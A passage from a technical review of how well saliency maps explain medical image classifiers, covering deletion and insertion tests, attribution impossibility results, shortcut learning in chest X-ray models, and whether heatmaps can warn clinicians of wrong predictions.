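Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the model's outputs. They mask images at random and train a small linear layer to turn the scores for the masked images into the model's predictions for the intact ones. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. But the correction assumes that random masking should leave the prediction unchanged, and some random masks cover the disease. The test is also then run on the corrected model, whereas clinicians would use the original.

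The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank saliency methods differently, which isn't surprising because these tests are all imperfect.

### How much the filling matters in medical images

Poolpol and colleagues measured how the choice of replacement for removed patches affects the deletion test on breast MRI. Their transformer classified scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5% and repeated the test with four kinds of replacement. In the table, lower scores are better. Gradient attention rollout is the class-specific form of attention rollout.

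| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When regions are removed with black patches, Grad-CAM is nearly indistinguishable from a random order, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is far better than the random order. Nearly all of this difference arises because the random order's score worsens from 0.355 to 0.512, while Grad-CAM's score hardly changes with the masking method.

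A network that gave every scan the same three probabilities would score exactly one third, because the researchers averaged over the three classes. The random order scored 0.355, which is close enough to suggest that the network probably stopped distinguishing between scans soon after the first black patches appeared, wherever they were. The researchers set these patches to ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans.

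Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a separate map for each class. When Poolpol and colleagues combined the maps for all three classes into one, its deletion score under attention masking rose to 0.475, which was not clearly better than random. COVID-GMIC also merges several maps before it chooses its patches. Its four maps probably have more in common because their labels are nested, but merging them could still weaken the link between the patches and any one prediction.

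The study used one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful map should describe a weak model as well as a strong one. That is true in principle, but the saliency methods might rank differently on another network.

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) tested Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout on four medical transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better. Their insertion scores mostly support this, but on deletion Grad-CAM did better in only four of the eight combinations of network and dataset. For one network on the blood cells, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.82 and rollout's was 0.60, where lower is better. Because the study did not include random removal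 for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.60 is a good score.

The same caution applies to chest X-rays. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports a deletion score of 0.558 for its new method on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, compared with 0.587 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.617 for Score-CAM. These differences are much smaller than the 0.157 change in the random order's score when the filling was changed on breast MRI. Qiu covered squares of the X-ray with the image's average brightness and compared the effect with the maps, so the low correlations could also partly reflect the choice of filling.

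In one chest X-ray study, a random mask beat most of the saliency methods. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested a network that sorted X-rays into normal, lung opacity and COVID-19. Their measure, the softmax information curve, resembles insertion. It starts from a completely blurred X-ray and restores the pixels that the map ranks highest. At each stage it relates the network's probability for the class to the amount of information in the picture, which Brima and Atemkeng measured by the entropy of its brightness values:

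H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. A picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8 bits. A higher area under the curve is better:

| Method | Area under the softmax information curve |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
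| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| Score-CAM | 0.491 |

On brain scans, the random mask scored best, at 0.705. Brima and Atemkeng suggest that it may have kept critical regions by chance, but that is unlikely to explain an average over more than 1,300 samples. If the mask consisted of scattered pixels, it more likely did well because they gave the network a rough view of the whole image. Hooker and colleagues' retrained network could recognise most photographs from a random tenth of the pixels. Grad-CAM, by contrast, restores one compact area first and leaves the rest blurred.

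Entropy is also a crude measure of what a picture shows, because shuffling its pixels would leave the entropy unchanged. About half of the X-rays in the collection were normal, so they had no abnormality to restore. When the curve was based on accuracy instead of probability, XRAI scored 0.055, and Grad-CAM and guided integrated gradients both scored 0.000. Brima and Atemkeng advise caution with the probability version. The result is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM's maps were worse than random, and stronger evidence that the measure favours scattered pixels.

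### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Better tests can't fix every problem, because some maps leave out the information that a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
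- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The difficulty is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness alone fixes the attribution. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a region, and the baseline is a black region:

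| How the output responds near the patient's value | Output for the patient | Output for the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays flat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It changes steeply | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It changes steeply | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The attribution depends on the model's output when the region is black, which may be very different from anything in the patient's X-ray. A model could therefore have an attribution of 0.5 whether it ignores small changes in brightness or reacts strongly to them, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that it is insensitive to them.

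The theorem generalises this to many features. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way near the patient and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with rectifiers easily meet this condition.

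Now suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Let the sensitivity of the user's rule be the rate at which it recognises sensitive models, and its specificity the rate at which it recognises insensitive ones, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise 80% of sensitive models, it can therefore guarantee recognising no more than 20% of insensitive ones. Labelling each model "sensitive" at random with 80% probability does equally well.

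This result concerns guarantees and doesn't prove that every SHAP map is wrong. A network trained on real X-rays might behave more regularly than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on digits, clothing and small photographs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, and so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, these tests concerned single pixels, and a patch of lung should have a larger and more regular effect on the prediction.

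The theorem doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, or to COVID-GMIC's maps, whose cells don't add up to the prediction, but this doesn't give either method a guarantee. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related negative result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score a whole group, which gives some support for working with patches instead of pixels.

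Bilodeau and colleagues' result doesn't rule out testing a model directly by changing the input and running it again. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change with the input, enough runs will detect any sensitivity above a chosen size. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to recognise over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when ten pixels change by up to 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Six patches are much more manageable, because they can be kept or replaced in only 2⁶ = 64 ways.

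### A test for the selected patches

A direct test of COVID-GMIC would keep the trained network fixed, unlike the mammography experiment in which the NYU group trained a new network on random patches. The selected regions can affect the final prediction through both the local network and the whole-image features. A researcher could separate these routes as follows:

1. Run the model normally, and record the positions of the six patches and the score for each time window before the sigmoid.
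2. Give the local network six replacement patches, but leave the whole image unchanged.
3. Replace the same six regions in the whole image, but give the local network the original patches.
4. Make both replacements.
5. Repeat the test with random lung patches, and compare the changes for each time window.

A researcher could fill the removed regions with patches from the same positions in X-rays of patients with clear lungs, blending in the edges. Real tissue resembles the model's training images more than a black square does, but the ribs may not line up, so the researcher should repeat the test with another filling, such as ROAD's. If the conclusion changes with the filling, the test hasn't shown whether the model uses the highlighted regions.

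These might be the results for one patient's 96-hour risk, if the whole-image part of the score falls from 1.2 to 0.5 and the patch part from 0.2 to −0.1:

| What changes | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| The patches in the local network | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| The same regions in the whole image | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The last layer is linear, so the two separate changes in the score, 0.3 and 0.7, must add up to the combined change of 1.0. This holds only while the patches stay in the same positions. The researcher can learn more from step 4 by also running it with new patches that the model selects from the altered X-ray. If the score then falls by much less than 1.0, the new patches probably contain similar evidence from elsewhere in the image.

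The random comparison has to differ between the two routes. In the whole image, the researcher can replace random lung regions with the same total area, counting overlaps once, and a similar arrangement to the selected ones. The local network receives only the six patches, so the researcher instead swaps them for random lung patches from the same X-ray. If the score barely changes, the local network's reading didn't depend on which parts of the lungs the model selected.

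Six random patches would often cover much of the same lung as the selected ones, which would hide a real difference. Repeating the test with one or two patches at a time would help, much as *Soft-CAM* (2025) covers the most highlighted squares of a medical image one after another. If the selected set were no different from 99 random sets for the same patient, it would change the prediction the most only 1% of the time. The test should include patients who didn't deteriorate, because their selected patches might affect the prediction by looking reassuring.

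In the local network, a researcher can test the effect of removing a single patch without filling it in. The researcher leaves the patch out of the average and rescales the other attention scores to add up to one, much like dropping a patch from a transformer. In the earlier example, leaving out patch B would lower the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.72, while leaving out patch A, which has the highest attention score, would raise it to 0.88.

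Each time window needs its own results because the windows share the same six patches but weight them differently. For example, replacing the patches might change the 96-hour risk much more than random replacements do, but change the 24-hour risk no more than random replacements do. It would then be misleading to show a clinician those patches as the reason for the 24-hour risk.

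## Can a heatmap reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

A model can depend on a highlighted region because it contains a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a marker that only one hospital puts on its X-rays. Shortcuts raise a model's AUC when the test images contain the same cue, so a good test result can hide them. Researchers often use heatmaps to look for them.

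### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept a third collection, from Indiana, for external testing. The labels gave pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. These are the AUCs:

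| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, although it did much worse within either hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients reached 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Because the rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of those two percentages.

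To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
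| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the networks did better on new patients from those hospitals and worse on patients in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern was the same whichever way the hospitals differed.

The well-known heatmaps in this study came not from the pneumonia networks but from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital. It identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. On some maps, the metal token that marks left and right stood out. The maps therefore show that a token can reveal the hospital. The evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited hospital differences comes from the experiment that varied the share of patients with pneumonia.

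Another network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could also use where the X-ray was taken as a shortcut. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours, so air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

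### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, described in a news article by their computer science department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021). They trained networks the same way as the published detectors and tested them on held-out images from the same sources and on images from elsewhere. Because chance events in training can lead to different models, they audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

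Performance stayed high on the held-out images, but accuracy fell by half on the external ones. The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset from a single region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. These networks also lost accuracy on external images.

The saliency maps highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The team also used generative adversarial networks, which can redraw an X-ray to show what distinguishes positive from negative cases. The detectors had learned cues that included text markers and the patient's position. Janizek warned that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only across many.

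In this audit, the external test revealed a problem, and the maps helped identify it. A similar problem could affect the data in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), which compares 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of other pneumonias. Any change in how hospitals took X-rays between the two periods could distinguish the two groups.

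### Planted tags, lines and blur

Nobody knows every cue a network might have learned from real X-rays, so researchers can add a shortcut themselves and check whether a saliency method highlights it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. They first added one of three cues to between 20% and 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. When every positive image had the cue, the AUC was almost 1.

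They then selected test images where adding the cue reversed the prediction, so the network clearly depended on it. Their main score was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the brightest 10% of the map. A random map would score about 0.1.

SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines. It assigns importance to whole segments of the image, and a small tag fits within one segment, while a long line crosses many. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly overall, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Attri-Net was the most consistent method. It is a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on those maps. In the examples with bright lines, only its maps showed the lines clearly.

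Attri-Net can also summarise what it has learned about a disease in a single picture. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts, and the text was readable in the model's summary for that finding. It also appeared faintly in the summary for oedema, although the researchers had not targeted oedema cases. The two conditions often occur together, so the model had learned the shortcut for oedema too.

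The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps help someone who doesn't. They added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as normal if every cue they tested moved fewer than 10%.

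The table shows the similarity of the maps (SSIM) for the tag in hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
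| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it, so the network may not be relying on a highlighted tag.

The last row shows the case where an auditor has no tagged images to inspect. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so the auditor would get little warning. The other methods gave less similar maps, but this isn't evidence of a shortcut either, because the maps of two normal networks can differ just as much. When the shortcut was the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew about it.

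Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts.

Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so it can test for reliance on a hospital tag only if the user thinks to specify one.

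*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a partly more optimistic result. It measures how much information about a shortcut the explanations contain, rather than whether people notice the shortcut. The explanations often contained a good deal of this information, but in a form that people usually couldn't see. Software that compares many maps might therefore find shortcuts that a clinician looking at one map would miss.

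### Shortcuts without a fixed location

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, introduced correlations with features that affect the whole X-ray. In one experiment, 90% of the training X-rays showing enlarged hearts came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 10% from NIH. In the test set the proportions were reversed. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when both collections contributed equally.

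In the other experiment, pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient (back to front or front to back). Reversing this correlation in the test set lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.20. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because it still relied on the beam direction.

The researchers then tried to correct the networks with boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia. One method, GradMask, penalises a network for being sensitive to pixels outside the box. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the box and penalises the network if its internal features change. If good maps indicate a sound model, the AUC and the overlap with the boxes should improve together. The table gives the overlap (IoU) for two kinds of map:

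| Training method | AUC | Overlap, gradient map | Overlap, occlusion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

ActDiff resisted the shortcut best, but its maps matched the boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask produced the best gradient maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. In the experiment with two hospitals, both methods improved the maps and the AUC, but a third method had the highest AUC (0.77), even though its gradient maps were no better than the ordinary network's.

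The maps did contain some evidence of the shortcuts. When Viviano and colleagues averaged maps over many images and ten networks, the networks trained with the hospital correlation relied more on the shoulder, and those trained with the beam correlation relied more on the shoulders and abdomen. But they saw this by comparing these networks with ones trained without the correlation, which a developer unaware of the shortcut wouldn't have.

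Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation, though they caution that their datasets were small and their reversals extreme. Their results are about average performance. Chapagai and colleagues studied individual predictions and found that scores based on saliency maps added almost nothing to a model's confidence for detecting errors at new hospitals.

### Where, but not what

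A tag in a corner of the X-ray occupies a few cells of the map, and little else there could explain a highlight. Inverted colours and scanner noise affect every cell. Age and beam direction change how the heart, ribs and lungs look, so their signs appear partly in the same places as signs of disease.

The class activation map shows how a cue that is present everywhere can disappear from the picture. Take the earlier 2 by 2 map with cells of 3, 1, 0 and −2 and a bias of −1, which gives a probability of 0.38. Suppose that noise from a particular scanner adds 2 to every cell:

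| | Cells of the map | Probability | Display from lowest to highest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scanner noise | 3, 1, 0, −2 | 0.38 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| With scanner noise | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.82 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

The scanner more than doubles the probability, but the picture doesn't change if the software stretches the colours from the lowest cell to the highest. Grad-CAM sets the −2 to zero before rescaling, so its display would change from 1, 0.33, 0, 0 to 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0. A clinician would probably interpret this change as more extensive disease.

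The hospital-recognition maps of Zech and colleagues could be misleading in a similar way. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in the network's grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. To make the strongest features visible, the researchers subtracted the average value from each map. This made the token stand out but removed from the maps the evidence spread across the rest of the image. Someone who saw only the final picture might conclude that covering the token would stop the network from recognizing the hospital.

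Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the tube often lies close to the trapped air. A highlight near the top of the lung would therefore be consistent with the model using either the air or the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. This gap, which can be measured without a heatmap, shows that drains matter to the model's performance.

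### Looking beyond single maps

Recent methods try to find shortcuts by comparing many maps or by examining something else. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present OSCAR, which tests whether a network uses cues related to a patient characteristic such as sex. It compares three networks:

- the network under audit, which might detect fluid around the lungs;
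- a network trained for the same task on data in which the finding is about equally common in men and women;
- a network trained to predict the patient's sex.

OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex network's more than the balanced network would lead us to expect. A partial correlation measures this. Suppose the rankings of the audited and sex networks have a correlation of 0.8, the audited and balanced networks 0.6, and the balanced and sex networks 0.5. The partial correlation is

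(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.72

If the first correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the result would be zero, because the similarity to the balanced network would explain all of that correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces, brain scans and CheXpert X-rays. Its correlations changed with the strength of the association between sex and disease in the training data, and could be used to distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The method works even if people can't see the cue, but someone still has to suspect that the model uses sex and have labels for it. Also, when two networks rank the same region highly, that does not by itself prove that they use the same feature. For example, breast tissue overlies the lower chest, where fluid also collects.

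Some shortcuts appear in different places in different images, which makes them hard to spot in an average over fixed regions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead groups saliency by the kind of object it falls on. In photographs, this revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. Applying the method to chest X-rays would require software that can outline tubes, markers and other objects.

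Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network, which earlier researchers had trained on X-rays and reports, and recorded how confident each classifier was. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread over the image affects early layers, while a coloured square affects later ones. Like the square, real drains affected later layers. In X-rays without pneumothorax, the classifiers at those layers were more confident when a drain was present.

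The results for scanner types were less clear. Confidence rose in early layers, as expected for a diffuse cue, but images from one manufacturer also had an "R" in the corner, and its test set contained only four cases of pneumothorax. The drain labels had problems too. Software produced the labels for X-rays without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers checked.

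Another approach is to look for shortcuts in the data before asking whether a model uses them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that detect a particular image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others, that property is an available shortcut. Such classifiers could do this in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

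Image editing can show what a highlighted region contains. *DeCoDEx* (2024) describes two experiments in which most X-rays with fluid around the lungs also had an extra feature, a black dot in the centre in one and real support devices in the other. When a standard method redrew the images to change the classifier's answer, it mostly changed the dot or the device and left the signs of disease unchanged. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist searched synthetic X-rays for cues such as catheters, and three radiologists then found the same cues in a large proportion of the real ones. *RoentMod* (2025) uses edited X-rays to find shortcuts and correct them. However, a program that removes a tube from an image may also change the lung behind it.

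### What a selected patch might contain

All of COVID-GMIC's patients had COVID-19 and came from one hospital system, so the model couldn't succeed by telling two image collections apart, which was the worst problem with the early COVID-19 detectors. The study also excluded patients already on a ventilator, which removed one obvious shortcut, the breathing tube.

Other signs of treatment may remain, such as monitoring leads, feeding tubes and lines into large veins. Very ill patients are also more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which changes the beam direction and their posture. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that networks trained with whole-image labels were prone to shortcuts, and that detailed annotations improved results on external data. COVID-GMIC was also trained with only whole-image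 labels.

Shortcuts are harder to define when a model makes a forecast. A catheter in a large vein may predict deterioration at any hospital, because doctors insert one when they are worried about a patient. A model that relied on the catheter could rank patients well by risk, but it would mostly repeat a judgement the doctors had already made.

The patches could hide such cues. A marker that lights up a single cell may not produce a patch but can still affect the final prediction through the whole-image features. A diffuse cue such as scanner noise would be present in every patch, so the local network could use it wherever the patches were placed.

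The most misleading case would be a patch that contains both an opacity and a tube. The clinician would see a plausible region with a high attention score, and replacing the whole patch would lower the predicted risk whichever cue the model used. To separate them, a researcher would have to edit the X-ray so that only one cue changes at a time, keeping the patch in the same place. These might be the results:

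| Contents of the patch | Score before the sigmoid | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and tube | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Opacity only | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Tube only | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Removing the tube lowers the score by 1.1, while removing the opacity lowers it by only 0.2. In this example the model depends mainly on the tube, even though the patch is centred on real disease.

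## Can a heatmap warn a clinician that a prediction is wrong?

Developers sometimes tell radiologists to doubt a prediction when its heatmap looks odd. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a model that recognises an uncommon type of breast tumour on ultrasound. The researchers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap highlighted areas outside the tumour or was mostly blue, the colour for low values.

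A heatmap can warn a clinician that a prediction is wrong only if wrong predictions tend to have odder maps than correct ones. Even perfectly faithful maps may not differ in this way. If a model uses the right part of the lung but classifies a harmless shadow there as a tumour, a faithful map will highlight that part and look normal.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues measured how well saliency maps separate right from wrong predictions. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then applied both to 25,554 other X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per model. Panels of radiologists provided the correct answers for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays.

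The main analysis covers positive predictions, which the researchers call flags. From 47% to 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

To score the maps automatically, the researchers defined anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's total value inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Suppose the chest covers half of an X-ray and contains 80% of the map's total value. The enrichment is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and the highest possible value for this X-ray is 2. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If the chest covered 70% of the image, the same 80% would give an enrichment of only 1.14, since an even map would put 70% there.

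Software outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers drew a slightly enlarged boundary around both. On average, this region contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. Enrichment is a coarse measure, because a highlight on the healthy lung scores as well as one on the diseased lung. It resembles a simple check a clinician might make of whether the model used the chest or something outside it, such as a marker in the corner.

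The researchers compared enrichment with the model's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive prediction. They measured this distance in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the scale of the score before the sigmoid. For example, a probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41 and a threshold of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39, so the confidence is about 1.8.

The AUCs below measure how well each quantity separates correct flags from wrong ones. The enrichment values come from Grad-CAM maps.

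| Model and site | Confidence | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |
| Vision transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Confidence is a modest warning signal, but enrichment is almost useless except for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. There, discarding the less confident half of the network's flags lowered the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while discarding the half with the lowest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%. At NIH, discarding the low-enrichment half raised the share of wrong flags slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

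A weak signal can still be useful if it adds new information, so the researchers tested whether enrichment improves a formula for estimating whether a decision is correct. The first version of the formula used the decision's confidence and how much the probability changes when the X-ray is mirrored. The second also used enrichment. They fitted both versions on half of the NIH test patients and applied them to the other half and to the outside hospitals. For flags, the largest improvement in AUC was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

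### Why wrong predictions have normal-looking maps

A DenseNet-121's class activation map adds up to its score, apart from the bias and a constant factor, so the map of a confident false positive must contain strong evidence somewhere. That evidence usually lies in the chest, where things that resemble disease are found. For example, the network might mistake a rib crossing a blood vessel for a nodule, and the map would then have a compact highlight over the lung, just as it would for a real nodule. Chapagai and colleagues found that the DenseNet-121's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and that fewer than 3% of its flags scored below 1.

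The transformer has no such exact link between map and score, and its Grad-CAM maps were much more diffuse, but enrichment also failed to identify its wrong predictions. The researchers repeated the test on smaller samples with LIME and SHAP, and the transformer's AUCs were all between 0.470 and 0.544.

Errors in the reference labels may also contribute. Some flags counted as wrong at NIH probably point to real disease that the software-extracted labels missed, and these flags would have the same kind of map as correct ones. This can't explain the results at Stanford, where radiologists supplied the labels.

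COVID-GMIC would be even harder to check in this way. A false alarm occurs when the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the patient doesn't. Many such patients will have real opacities, so a patch centred on an opacity could show the patient's disease accurately even though the forecast is wrong.

### When the warning sign reverses

For the DenseNet-121, the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed between hospitals. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. With that weight, raising enrichment by one standard deviation would lower a flag's estimated chance of being correct from 50% to 48%. When the researchers refitted the formula in Hanoi, the weight was +0.348, and the same increase in enrichment would raise the estimate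 from 50% to 59%.

With the NIH formula, adding enrichment lowered the AUC in Hanoi from 0.669 to 0.646, so a hospital there that used the formula would have trusted the wrong maps. Refitting the formula with local labels removed this drop, but the improvement of 0.009 was too small to distinguish from zero.

The likely cause is the mix of findings. At NIH, flags for an enlarged heart had a typical enrichment of 1.94, compared with 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. Suppose every heart flag scores 1.94 and every infiltration flag 1.44, so that enrichment contains no information about correctness within either finding. Two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind:

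| | Correct heart flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Hospital B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.40 |

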